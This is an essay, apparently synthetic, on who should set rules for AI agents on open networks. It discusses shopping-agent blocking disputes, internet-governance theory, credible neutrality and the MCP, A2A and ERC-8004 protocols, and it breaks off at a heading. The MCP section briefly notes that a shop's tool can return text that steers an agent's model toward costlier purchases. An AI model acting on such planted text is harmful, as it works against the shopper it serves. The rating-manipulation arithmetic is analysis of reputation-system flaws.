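# Who should set the rules for AI agents on open networks: neutral protocols, companies or states

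## What the question is, and where rules for agents can take hold

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, messaging or paying, to carry out a task for someone. Until late 2025, agents fell well short of most of what people might want from them online. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported that by November 2026 Meta, OpenAI and other companies were releasing agents that shop for consumers, and that some retailers let the agents in while others, including Amazon, blocked them.

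No one owns the internet these agents work on. A shop runs its website, a bank runs its accounts and a government makes law for its territory, but no single body sets the rules for a task that involves all three. Some people think these rules should come from shared technical standards that apply to every agent, some from the companies that run AI models and websites, and some from governments.

### The basic terms

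An AI agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The term comes from law, where it has a stricter meaning. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes an American legal definition of agency as a relationship between two persons, in which the principal agrees that the agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Software gives no consent that a court would recognise, so calling someone an AI agent's principal does not settle who is responsible for what the agent does.

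The word "agent" does capture delegation. An agent plans a sequence of steps and pursues a task for longer, and with less supervision, than a chatbot used as a tool to draft an email. Agents also differ from the bots that websites have fought for decades. A price-scraping bot can read every page of a shop each hour, which no human visitor could do. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, point out that a user can confine an agent to tasks that the user is already able and entitled to do. They concede that agents can also work at superhuman scale, so the difference depends as much on how people use the software as on the software itself.

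A protocol is a published set of technical rules by which independent programs communicate or transact. Browsers and web servers from unrelated firms can exchange pages because they follow the same protocol. An open network is one that anyone may join by following its protocols, without asking an owner. The internet is the largest example. A platform is a service whose single operator decides who may use it and how. Most platforms run on an open network, so an agent can send a request to Amazon's servers without anyone's permission, but Amazon can refuse it.

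Some open networks keep even their accounts without an operator. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers that agree on each new entry under common rules. Bitcoin is the best-known example. In *Blockchain Technology Overview*, an introduction from the US standards institute NIST, Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) explain that in normal operation nobody can change an entry once the network has published it. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written when someone calls it. For example, it might hold a buyer's money and release it once the buyer confirms delivery. The network's computers run the program, so stopping one machine does not stop the contract.

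A model provider is a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it, which the company can end. If a model is open-weight, anyone with suitable hardware can download its files and run it, and the company that trained it has no practical way to recall the copies.

### What each rule-setter can do

A protocol determines what is technically valid. Chaffer gives Bitcoin as an example in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*. Its protocol defines how users transmit transactions, how the network validates them and how a cryptographic signature proves ownership. If a payment has a bad signature, the other computers discard it and no money moves. Such a rule works the same way in every country and needs no police, but it covers only what a computer can check. For example, a computer can verify that a certain key signed an order for shoes, but it cannot determine from the signature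 whether the seller lied about the leather.

Companies grant and withdraw service. They can use judgement and act within minutes for reasons that no one could write into a protocol in advance, such as a suspicion that a customer is committing fraud. Their authority covers only their own service, so a shop that refuses an agent cannot make other shops refuse it too.

A state can give orders, such as telling a bank to freeze an account or a shop to open its doors, and it can fine or imprison people who disobey, including people who never agreed to anyone's terms of service. To do this, it needs a person, a firm or a machine within reach. Chaffer frames the coming choice as one between platform authority and protocol authority. This leaves the state in the background, which is a large omission because both platforms and protocols depend on people whom some state can reach.

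### Buying a pair of shoes

Suppose someone tells an agent to buy running shoes in size 42 for no more than $120. The purchase passes through several control points, which are places where someone can allow, refuse or stop an agent's action.

The agent first hands the instruction to an AI model, which plans how to search, compare, choose and pay. If the model belongs to a provider, the provider can train it to decline certain requests, or can close the customer's account. The provider has no reason to refuse an order for one pair of running shoes, but it might refuse an order for counterfeits. If the principal runs an open-weight model at home, only the principal holds this control point.

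The agent also has to run somewhere. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes one arrangement from a court record. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's own computer. Its built-in assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions. The shop exchanges data with the user's computer, never with Perplexity's servers. Perplexity can stop the task by withholding the instructions, and the maker of the operating system could bar the browser. Other agents run on rented machines in a data centre, where the cloud company could end the rental. Device makers and cloud companies have these powers because agents run on their systems. The public disputes over shopping agents in 2026 arose at the next step in the chain, the website.

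In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's agent, citing security, privacy and transparency. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant entirely. Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, welcomed the same agent, according to *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026). Other retailers chose something in between. *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026) found that the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but doesn't let agents use its own checkout. When a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent takes over the basket. The same instruction may therefore lead to a purchase,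 a handover to another agent or a refusal, depending on the retailer.

Some of these refusals matter more than others. According to PYMNTS, about 61 million US consumers start their shopping research with AI, but 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's own website. A principal therefore loses much more when an agent is shut out of Amazon than when it is shut out of a typical shop.

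A company other than the shop may refuse the agent. Cloudflare, which shields websites from attacks and unwanted traffic, now blocks agents by default on pages that carry advertising, as PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (2026) reported. If the best review of the shoes is on such a page, the agent may never read it, even though the reviewer made no decision about agents.

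A shop that admits agents may want to know whose agent has arrived. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, list what it would need to ask: who authorised the agent, to do exactly what, for how long, and whether anyone can check and revoke the permission. Chan, Wei and Huang (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared systems that would attribute an agent's actions to a particular human or legal entity, partly to build trust and partly to deter misuse. Visa and Mastercard have proposed schemes of this sort, in which the agent carries a digital credential. The issuer can withhold or cancel the credential, and the shop can refuse credentials from an issuer it distrusts. A protocol can specify the credential's format and how to check it, but someone still has to decide which issuers to accept.

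If the agent then pays by card, the principal's bank, the card network and the shop's payment processor can each decline the payment. A blockchain payment doesn't need a bank's approval, because the network's computers check the signature and the balance. The shop can still refuse to take that kind of money.

Finally, the shoes have to travel from a warehouse in some country to an address, perhaps across a border, and a court or customs officer can stop the box. If the principal had ordered a data file instead, this last control point would not exist.

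Except at the border, no government official handles the ordinary shoe purchase. A state mostly acts by giving orders to whoever holds one of the other control points, and the shoe purchase involves plenty of firms it could order to act. But when an open-weight model on a home computer buys a data file from another agent set up the same way and pays on a blockchain, the state has few firms to give orders to, perhaps only the two internet access companies. Much of the disagreement over who should govern agents arises because some people have the first kind of purchase in mind and others the second.

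### An older argument about the internet

Engineers, companies and governments already share authority over the internet, and they have argued for thirty years about how to divide it. Engineers wrote TCP/IP, the basic protocols that carry data between networks. Companies built services on top of those protocols, and governments made laws for the people at either end of a connection.

In February 1996 the United States enacted a telecommunications law that restricted indecent speech online. Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, responded with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996), a manifesto addressed to the governments of the industrial world. He told them that they had no sovereignty over the internet, that their concepts of property and identity were based on matter, which did not exist there, and that the people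 of the internet would settle their own conflicts by their own means. But he conceded that governments would go on ruling people's bodies. This concession is bigger than it looks, because everyone who writes a protocol or runs a server has a body and so remains under a government's rule.

A few years later, in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, the legal scholar Lessig agreed with Barlow that people online were hard to govern, but did not think this would last. TCP/IP makes them hard to govern because it moves data without regard to its content or sender. But people wrote that code and can add to it. Lessig expected businesses to layer systems for identifying users on top of the old protocols, with or without a government's help, until behaviour online became easy to control. In this sense code regulates as law does. It determines what a user can do, and whoever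 writes it makes a choice about values.

In Lessig's example, a certificate could prove only that its holder is an adult, or it could reveal the holder's name, address and citizenship every time. A credential for the shoe-buying agent could likewise prove only that a real cardholder has approved spending up to $120, or it could give the shop the principal's whole identity. Engineers can build either kind, but Lessig thought the privacy-protecting one would appear only if the market or the law demanded it. He also warned that when government steps aside, private interests take its place.

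In *Who Controls the Internet?*, Goldsmith and Wu (2006) defended the territorial state, arguing that national governments still govern the internet because they can coerce the local firms that users depend on. In their best-known case, a French judge ordered Yahoo to block French users from Nazi material, and Yahoo removed it worldwide. They also showed that eBay, which had called itself a self-governing community, relied on American courts and police against fraud. They answered the objection that skilled users can evade controls by arguing that controls need not be perfect to be effective.

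Movius (2007), reviewing Goldsmith and Wu's book, thought that it used Barlow as a straw man and paid too little attention to the people who do evade controls. Movius also doubted that the Yahoo case proved technology had come to serve territorial law, since Yahoo followed the strictest country's rule everywhere instead of using the location filter the judge had in mind. Mueller (2006), in *The New Cyber-Conservatism*, called the book's triumphalism about the nation-state premature. These objections do not undermine the book's central point that a state can put pressure on a firm that stands between the user and the network. The errand between two home computers is a harder case for their argument because it removes most of those firms.

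### Power, right and results

Barlow told governments that they had "no moral right to rule us" and, in the same sentence, no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". These are separate claims, one about right and one about power, and either could be true without the other. Elsewhere in the declaration he made a claim about results, saying that the internet's unwritten codes already gave its society more order than governments could impose. Goldsmith and Wu also combine these kinds of claim. Their evidence is mostly about power, but they hold that rule by nation-states on the whole reflects what most people want. Using China as an example, Movius objected that a government's success in controlling the internet does nothing to justify the control.

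The dispute over agents mixes the same questions. Amazon's blocking of Muse shows that it has some power to do so, but not whether it has the right. Pattison and colleagues would put the burden of justifying the block on Amazon. In their view, a user who is entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authorised agent, and a platform should restrict agents only to address concrete harms, by the least restrictive means available. American law has not settled the point. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held in Amazon v. Perplexity that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, but the judges said they were establishing no new legal regime for agents (quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2026).

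Even if Pattison and colleagues are right about what users may claim, shops that must admit nearly every agent could suffer more fraud and pass the cost on to all their customers. A company's rules may work very well because its staff spot attacks early and shut them down, yet the people who live under those rules may never have had a say in them.

Each question also needs different evidence. We can find out who has power by looking at who holds the control points and what happened when somebody tried to use them. Judging results requires comparing places or periods with different rules, and few such comparisons exist because agents are so new. Measurement can't settle who has the right to make rules, because that depends on consent, ownership and fair treatment. The answers still affect one another. A right to forbid something means little if nobody can enforce the ban, and most people will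 think less of an authority whose rules keep failing them.

Defenders of protocols call a rule credibly neutral if it visibly treats everyone alike and no one can easily bend it for or against a particular party. Their boldest claim is that such a rule deserves a kind of acceptance that a company's terms of service do not.

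## What makes a protocol neutral, and why that might justify its authority

The usual definition of credible neutrality comes from *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* (Buterin, 2020), an essay for the website Nakamoto by a co-founder of Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts. Buterin observed that some people get upset when a government spends 5% of GDP on particular projects or industries, yet don't mind when the same government reallocates far more capital by enforcing property rights. He thought this was partly inconsistent, but he also saw a sound intuition in it. People will accept very large consequences from a rule that doesn't name specific winners.

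Buterin defines credible neutrality as a property of what economists call mechanisms, which turn inputs from many people into a decision they care about. An auction, for example, uses bids to determine a buyer and a price. A mechanism is credibly neutral if anyone who looks at its design can easily see that it does not discriminate for or against specific people. When Buterin wrote, Ethereum paid 2 ETH, its own currency, to anyone whose computer added the next block of entries to its record, and he counted this as credibly neutral. A rule that gives Bob 1,000 coins for writing a lot of code is not credibly neutral, even if Bob deserves them.

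Neutral treatment is not always credible. If Amazon's fraud team judged every shopping agent by the same standard, including Amazon's own, the treatment would be neutral, but no outsider could confirm it, so a rival would be unwise to build a business on it. Buterin wants neutrality to be plain enough that a relatively uneducated observer can see it, even despite hostile propaganda. People also need to know that everyone else sees it, because they will not commit to a network they expect others to abandon.

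### The four rules

Buterin's first rule for building such a mechanism is to write no specific people or outcomes into it, which prevents open favouritism. For example, shops may ask agents to carry digital credentials. A protocol follows the rule if it lets an agent present a credential from any issuer in a published format, but breaks it if it accepts only Visa's credentials. Under the rule, what participants do should determine who succeeds, as when customers stop buying a useless product and its maker goes bankrupt.

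The second rule is to publish the code and let anyone check that it runs as published. Otherwise an operator could announce one rule and apply another. People's data can still stay private. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, and engineers could use one to build the privacy-protecting credentials that Lessig described.

Third, the mechanism should be simple, because complex rules can hide favouritism. If a shared directory ranked shoe shops for agents by delivery time, return rate, years in business and forty other weighted factors, someone could adjust the weights until one retailer always came first, without its name appearing in the code. Favouring a particular firm is much harder with only one or two factors, though a simple rule can still favour a broad group such as the rich, as Buterin admits.

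The last rule is to change the mechanism rarely. People who write a rule today can't know exactly who will benefit from it in five years, so they can't easily rig it for their friends. Each revision gives them another chance to do so, with current information about who would gain. Ethereum's own community made an exception in 2016, when it undid a large theft.

A rule can meet all four requirements and still be bad. Deciding murder trials by coin toss would meet them, but nobody would think the coin toss had any authority. Buterin similarly says that a mechanism can be both credibly neutral and terrible. Blockchains paid all miners (the operators whose computers add new blocks) on equal terms and treated all developers equally by paying none of them. He doubted that the last 20% of miners contributed more than the developers did. Where no neutral mechanism works, he would accept a less neutral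 one for a time, preferably one that expires unless people renew it or that they can abandon if it goes wrong.

### The case for protocol authority

The case for giving protocols authority therefore needs more than neutrality. Much of the rest comes from Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt. In *Protocols, Not Platforms* (2019), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he proposed that social media should work like email, with many companies offering competing services over shared rules. His subject was speech, not agents, but his arguments and Buterin's together support a more general one:

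1. People who depend on a network are exposed to anyone who can change its rules after they have joined.
2. A platform's owner can change the rules alone. No one can do this to a credibly neutral protocol.
3. People can leave a service that runs on an open protocol, or copy the protocol and start again under other rules, without losing most of what they had.
4. Rules that people can check, that treat them alike and that they could escape have a better claim to be followed than rules set by an owner they cannot afford to leave.
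5. So where an open protocol can do the job, its rules should take precedence over a platform's.

There is plenty of evidence for the first two premises. In its early years Twitter encouraged outside developers to build on its service as if it were an open protocol, then closed it under commercial pressure. In August 2026, as Techdirt reported, its successor X sent legal letters to Nitter and XCancel, two services that let people read posts without visiting X. Both shut down. X's lawyers accused Nitter of scraping data against X's rules, but Masnick thinks the accusation has little legal basis. Journalists and researchers lost a tool they had used for years, and many of Wikipedia's citations broke. Posts on Bluesky, which runs on an open protocol, remain readable through several independent programs. Masnick sits on Bluesky's board, so he has a stake in the comparison.

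In *How the Internet Became a Tool for Domination and Control* (The UnPopulist, 2026), Masnick argued that such reversals follow from how platforms are built. He drew on the writer Cory Doctorow's account of "enshittification", in which a platform first treats its users well, then exploits them for the benefit of its business customers, and finally exploits those customers too. It can do this because users who leave would lose their community. Masnick added that governments put pressure on the same chokepoints to control what people say and hear. If no single company runs the network, a censor has no single company to threaten. That would also make legitimate orders harder to enforce, such as a court order to stop a fraud.

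Masnick's main evidence for the third premise is email. A person who dislikes Gmail can switch providers and still write to everyone, including Gmail users, so Google has a reason to treat its users well. Newcomers also benefit. Protonmail could start small because its first customers could exchange messages with anyone who had email. Similarly, the maker of a new shopping agent could reach every shop that follows a common protocol and chooses to admit the agent, without negotiating with each one.

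Leaving is not always as easy as Masnick suggests. Someone with a gmail.com address has to give it up when they switch providers, and may lose the login for dozens of other accounts with it. Dissenters can copy a blockchain's code and its whole record and carry on under different rules, but they cannot make other users join them. If nearly all the shops stay with the original, the right to copy it is of little use to a shopper. The third premise therefore holds best where people can change provider and stay on the same network, as they can with email, and is much weaker where they would have to leave the network.

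### From open protocols to open AI

Masnick expects the leading AI companies to do what earlier platforms did and build something useful, attract users, lock them in and exploit the chokepoints. He is still hopeful, because of open-weight models and because he thinks models are becoming interchangeable. He also thinks much of an agent's value comes from the user's data and accumulated context, which the user can keep in files at home. If he is right, users could change their agent's model about as easily as they change email providers.

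Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, similarly argued for a balance of power in the company's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026, rejecting the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. He wants capable AI in as many hands as possible, partly through open models, so that people and institutions keep one another in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today.

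His essay is mostly about who gets AI and barely covers the rules for agents dealing with one another. But even two brilliant lawyers need a court whose procedure both accept, so giving everyone a capable agent makes shared rules more pressing. It might also strengthen the case for protocols, since nobody would want a rival's company to control those rules.

Masnick replied two days later in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026). He agreed with nearly everything Zuckerberg had written about open models, as did Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has worked to destroy Meta's business model. But he did not trust Zuckerberg to follow through. Meta had launched Threads, its rival to Twitter, with a promise to support ActivityPub, an open protocol for social networks. Techdirt recounts that Meta put this work into "maintenance mode" once Threads had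 grown. The episode supports the second premise, because Meta could withdraw its commitment to openness whenever it stopped being useful.

Zuckerberg's plan for sharing out computing power has the same weakness. Meta would offer a free version of its AI and use an auction to set the price of additional use, which is meant to guarantee everyone the lowest possible price. Auctions are among Buterin's standard examples of a mechanism, and the rules of this one need not name any winners. But Meta would run it, and nothing in the essay commits the company to let outsiders check the results or to keep the rules unchanged, so for now even a fair auction would be company policy.

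### A fee on every message

Suppose agents exchange offers over an open network whose protocol charges every sender $0.001 per message. This rule is credibly neutral because it names nobody, any computer can check the payment, it has one parameter, and its designers promise not to change it.

At a fee of $0.001 per message, an honest agent that sends 100 messages to find a plumber pays 10 cents, and a spammer who sends 10 million pays $10,000. If the spammer earns an average of $0.002 per message, the campaign brings in $20,000 and makes a profit of $10,000. The fee stops only senders who gain less than $0.001 from each message.

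If the designers tripled the fee, the honest agent would pay 30 cents and the spammer would now lose $10,000. But a fraudster who earns a cent per message would still make $70,000 from 10 million of them, while a charity sending flood warnings to 10 million people would owe $30,000 and earn nothing. The fee sorts messages by their worth to the sender, which can be high even when the messages are harmful.

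A better rule could use what the recipients know. The sender could put down a deposit of 5 cents per message and get it back unless the recipient rejects the message, in which case the recipient keeps the money. The agent looking for a plumber would normally end up paying nothing. If one recipient in ten rejected the spam, the spammer would lose $50,000 in deposits and earn only $20,000. This rule also treats everyone alike, and it separates welcome messages from unwelcome ones much better.

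It also creates new problems. The flood-warning charity would have to find $500,000 for deposits before sending anything. Swindlers could open thousands of accounts, sign up for newsletters and keep every deposit. To stop them, the designers would need rules about who counts as a genuine recipient, and each rule would make the system more complex and give someone room to hide a privilege. Drawing on participants' judgement can improve neutral rules a good deal, but it tends to remove some of the simplicity that made them credible.

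### Designers' choices and unequal means

The media theorist Alexander Galloway argued in *Protocol* (2004) that decentralised networks are still controlled, through the protocol itself. A computer that doesn't follow the protocol can't take part. Galloway contrasted TCP/IP, which lets computers exchange data directly, with the domain name system, which translates names such as amazon.com into network addresses through a hierarchy with a single root. Both protocols are open, but their designers put control in very different places. The designers of the message fee also made a choice, because charging by the message, charging by the word and giving every person a free allowance would each favour different people.

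Buterin grants part of this point when he writes that "neutrality is never total". He claims that a choice everyone can read, and that names nobody, is harder to abuse than a decision made in private. That is a good answer to the objection that protocols are no more neutral than company policies. But it leaves open who got to make the choice, and authorship of the agent protocols is very unequal. Buterin's four rules apply to the finished mechanism and don't cover whom the designers should have consulted, although people affected by a rule often care about that as much as about its wording.

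Equal rules can also favour people with greater means. Buterin acknowledges that payments for mining favour those with access to hardware and cheap electricity. The advantage may be larger with AI agents, because a protocol that treats every agent alike favours people who can run more of them. Someone with enough computing power can run 10,000 agents, and the protocol will treat each one the same as a pensioner's only agent. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, cites an estimate that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. She argues that AI for everyone will never happen if Meta and its peers monopolise that power, however widely they share their models. Unequal access to computing power also limits Masnick's hopes for open-weight models, since a free model is much less useful to someone who can't afford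 the machines to run it well.

Platforms also favour the rich and can make private deals with them, which may be enough reason to prefer a protocol to a platform. This argument is less persuasive against a democratic state, which gives each citizen one vote regardless of wealth. A protocol could copy that principle by counting people instead of agents or coins, but it would then need a way to tell that 10,000 accounts belong to one person. Buterin suggested using centralised methods for this until decentralised ones exist. Equality between people may therefore depend on an institution that checks identities and that participants have to trust.

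### Harm to people who never joined

Suppose two agents use the message network to trade a stolen list of hospital patients. Both pay the fee and get what they wanted. The patients never used the network, so they can't protect themselves by leaving it, and the traders' acceptance of the rules doesn't bind them. The argument for protocol authority relies on participants' freedom to leave, so it doesn't apply to outsiders. Changing the fee wouldn't help the patients either, because the network's computers can't check where a list came from.

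One of the two replies in Masnick's 2019 essay is that people could choose their own filters. A user might subscribe to a filter run by a civil liberties group and adjust its settings, while another picked a stricter one. Widely disliked speakers would lose most of their audience without a central ban. This is attractive for speech, where much of the dispute is about what people want to see. But it does not help the patients, because a filter protects only the people who use it, and both traders wanted the deal.

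Masnick's other reply deals with plainly criminal material. He points out that criminal communities already exist, often on hidden parts of the internet, and that it is mostly the police who deal with them. He adds that open protocols might even make police work easier, because investigators could run their own monitoring tools. He sees little reason to think the problem would be very different in a world of protocols. Even if he is right, he still leaves the protection of outsiders to the state, so a neutral protocol can't be the only source of rules.

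Buterin seems comfortable with this kind of division. According to Crypto News Navigator, he wrote in 2026 that neutrality is a virtue for protocols such as HTTP, Bitcoin and Ethereum, but that individuals should state their principles openly and criticise what they find incompatible with them. On this view, the network should carry everyone's messages on equal terms, and people should use judgement about what they build on it. The position is coherent, but it helps the patients only if someone with good judgement can also stop the sale.

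### Why open protocols end up in few hands

The remaining objection comes from within internet engineering. In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023), written mainly for protocol designers, Nottingham calls a function centralised when one entity or a small group can exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from it. He argues that open technical standards may be necessary to prevent this but are not sufficient, because the causes are often economic and outside the control of standards bodies.

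His account of email complicates Masnick's favourite example. The email protocols let anyone run a mail server. But spam led operators to add increasingly complicated defences, and running a server became so burdensome that most organisations had reason to hand the job to a specialist. Large providers also use their own methods to identify spam. If one of them rejects mail from a small server, the small operator can no longer reach a great many people and has little recourse. The large provider has this power even though the protocol applies the same rules to both servers.

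The message fee failed to solve the problem of spam. A neutral rule could not reliably tell harmful messages from valuable ones, so somebody had to use judgement, and large companies could do that more cheaply and with more data. In this case, the limits of neutrality helped cause concentration.

Open protocols can be less profitable and slower to change than company platforms. Masnick compares Usenet, an open protocol for discussion groups, with Reddit, a similar platform. Usenet's servers never made much profit, and changing the protocol required agreement among many different parties, whereas Reddit's engineers can change whatever they like. The rule against frequent changes protects users from a self-interested owner, but it also delays fixes when attackers find a new method, and those using AI agents can try new methods quickly.

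Nottingham notes that many cryptocurrencies, which set out to remove the central control found in ordinary money, also show considerable concentration in mining or voting power and in who holds the funds. He wrote in a later article, *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralization?*, that centralisation has "a habit of popping up elsewhere" when someone reduces one form of it. He doesn't regard all centralisation as bad. Some functions, such as the root of the domain name system, need a single authority, and others, such as card processing, benefit from the full attention of a few specialists.

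Masnick's best reply is that a dominant email provider still has less power than the owner of a platform. Google cannot stop its users from moving to another provider and writing to the same people, whereas X could shut off the alternative ways of reading its posts by sending two letters. Nottingham's evidence is consistent with this, but it shows that the protection is uneven. Users can leave a provider, but a small sender whose mail that provider rejects has no other way to reach that provider's customers.

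The same split is likely to arise with agents. A person whose agent screens incoming offers could replace a bad filter within minutes, but a small shop blocked by the most popular filter would lose most of its customers even though it followed the protocol. The company behind the filter would not have to satisfy any of Buterin's four rules.

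## How agent protocols work, and who decides what they say

Buterin's four rules apply to a protocol once someone has written it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different makers pass tasks to one another. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains, defines public registries that record agents' identities and how well they have done their work. Large technology companies lead the work on MCP and A2A, while ERC-8004 took shape in a public forum where anyone can post.

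### MCP: connecting an agent to tools

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, began MCP as an internal project and published it in November 2024. A year later the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which now hosts the protocol, counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted MCP by then.

The guide *MCP Concepts* distinguishes three roles. The host is the application people use, such as Claude's desktop app, and it controls which servers the agent may connect to and with what permissions. A client is the connector inside the host that talks to a server. The server belongs to whoever offers the tool, such as a shoe shop.

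Suppose the shoe-buying agent connects to such a shop. The client requests a list of the server's tools and receives their names and descriptions. One tool might search the shop's stock by size and maximum price. The host passes the list to the AI model, which picks that tool and fills in size 42 and $120. The client sends the request, the server runs the search, and the model uses the results to plan its next step. Without MCP, the agent's maker would have to write separate code for each shop, or the agent would have to read web pages made for people.

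The protocol changed substantially in July 2026. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* explains that connections used to begin with an opening exchange, after which the server could assign a session number and had to look up that session's stored details for every later request. The new version drops sessions, so any of a company's machines can answer any request. The project's own announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) says the release also contains breaking changes, meaning that some older software will stop working until its makers update it. The change fits poorly with Buterin's advice to change a mechanism rarely, but it made large services much easier to run and did not obviously favour anyone.

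MCP's main weakness is that it connects software whose developers often have no prior relationship. When an ordinary app requests access to a user's calendar, its developer has usually registered the app with the calendar company beforehand. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, notes that MCP clients and servers often connect without this registration, so an attacker can trick a user into granting access. The protocol's maintainers are working on remedies, including registries of trusted servers, though someone would have to decide which servers to list. A dishonest shop could also describe its tool falsely, or return text that steers the model towards a more expensive pair of shoes, without breaking any rule of the protocol.

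### A2A: passing work between agents

An agent that offers a service through A2A publishes an agent card, a structured file that lists what the agent can do and how to reach it. If the shoe buyer wants delivery by Friday, the buyer's agent can read the cards of several couriers' agents, choose one that serves the right city and send it the task. The courier's agent can then report its progress and return a tracking number. This works regardless of which AI model each agent uses.

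Google launched A2A in April 2025, and IBM merged a rival protocol into it that August. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes how Huawei uses A2A on phones. Huawei's assistant, Celia, hands long tasks to agents in other companies' apps. Users can also send a message or start a call on WeChat through Celia.

An agent's owner writes its agent card, so the card's claims may be untrue. Since version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, owners have been able to sign their cards cryptographically. The signature lets a reader check who issued the card and that nobody has altered it, but not whether its claims are true. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) objected that A2A assumed the two agents already trusted each other, and they proposed *ERC-8004* as a standard for agents that don't.

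### ERC-8004: a public record of agents

ERC-8004 has three registries, each a smart contract. The Identity Registry gives an agent a permanent number and links it to a file with the agent's name, description and service addresses, which may include an A2A card or an MCP server. The Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients. The Validation Registry lets an agent ask a third party to check its work. The checker might repeat the job with its own money at stake, or verify a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly, and then post a score.

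A buyer's agent could therefore look up an unknown courier's number, read what earlier clients reported and see whether anyone had checked the courier's work. No company would have to run the directory, and nobody could quietly delete a bad review.

The registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries up to 13 May. They found no Validation Registry in use on any of the three main networks, so the most demanding of the planned checks did not yet exist there.

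People had registered 173,473 agents by then, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed any service. On Ethereum, 53% had never had a file. Some of this is harmless, since people reserve names for later use and some platforms register agents in bulk for their customers. But the number of registrations is a very poor measure of how many agents are operating.

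### Buying a good score

The feedback has worse problems. The contract bars an agent's owner from rating the agent, but the owner can open a new account and rate it from there. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. Reviewers also don't have to show that they dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues found that 98.7% of the feedback on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and nearly all on BNB Smart Chain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

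An agent's score, in its simplest form, is the average of its ratings. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one further rating v moves the average to a target t when

v = (n + 1)t − nm.

If an agent has nine ratings that average 60, its owner needs only one rating of 360 (10 × 90 − 9 × 60) to raise the average to 90. This is possible because the deployed contract accepts numbers with up to 38 zeros, rather than capping ratings at 100. A large negative rating can also ruin a competitor's average. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

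Even if every rating were capped at 100, the owner could still raise the agent's average cheaply. If the agent has n ratings averaging m, reaching an average of t takes n(t − m)/(100 − t) perfect ratings, or 9 × 30/10 = 27 in the example. The median network fee for a rating on Base was $0.0027, so 27 ratings would cost about seven cents. Most agents have so few ratings that raising their averages would take even less effort. The median agent on each network needed only one more perfect rating to reach 90.

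Xiong and colleagues traced which account first funded each account that reviewed agents, and flagged reviewers who shared a funder. These made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without their feedback, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings. A shared funder doesn't prove fraud, because a company might set up accounts for many honest customers. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents, one after another, which looks much more like the work of software than of customers.

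So far there has been little to steal. The median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in payments that the researchers could trace. But *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for limiting such payments, points out that the registry does not cap losses if a buyer's agent treats a high score as enough reason to pay.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* warns that fake reviewers can inflate an agent's reputation, and it expects other people to build services that work out which reviewers deserve trust. One version also required an agent to authorise each client before that client could leave feedback. The deployed contracts don't require this. The rule would have had its own flaw, since a dishonest agent could authorise only its friends.

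Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a real payment and limiting each person's influence, however many accounts they open. Payments would make cheating more expensive, but someone with two accounts could send the same money back and forth between them and lose only the fees. Limiting each person's influence would require the identity checks that Buterin hoped to decentralise eventually.

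Even an accurate registry helps only after an agent has acted. If a courier's agent takes the money and the shoes never arrive, the client can post a complaint, and other agents may avoid that courier. A smart contract that still holds the payment could withhold it. But nothing in ERC-8004 can make the courier deliver the shoes, or undo the trade between the two agents that exchanged a stolen list of hospital patients. Agents can also browse, send messages and pay without registering, and an owner whose agent has a bad record can abandon its number and register a new one.

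### The Agentic AI Foundation

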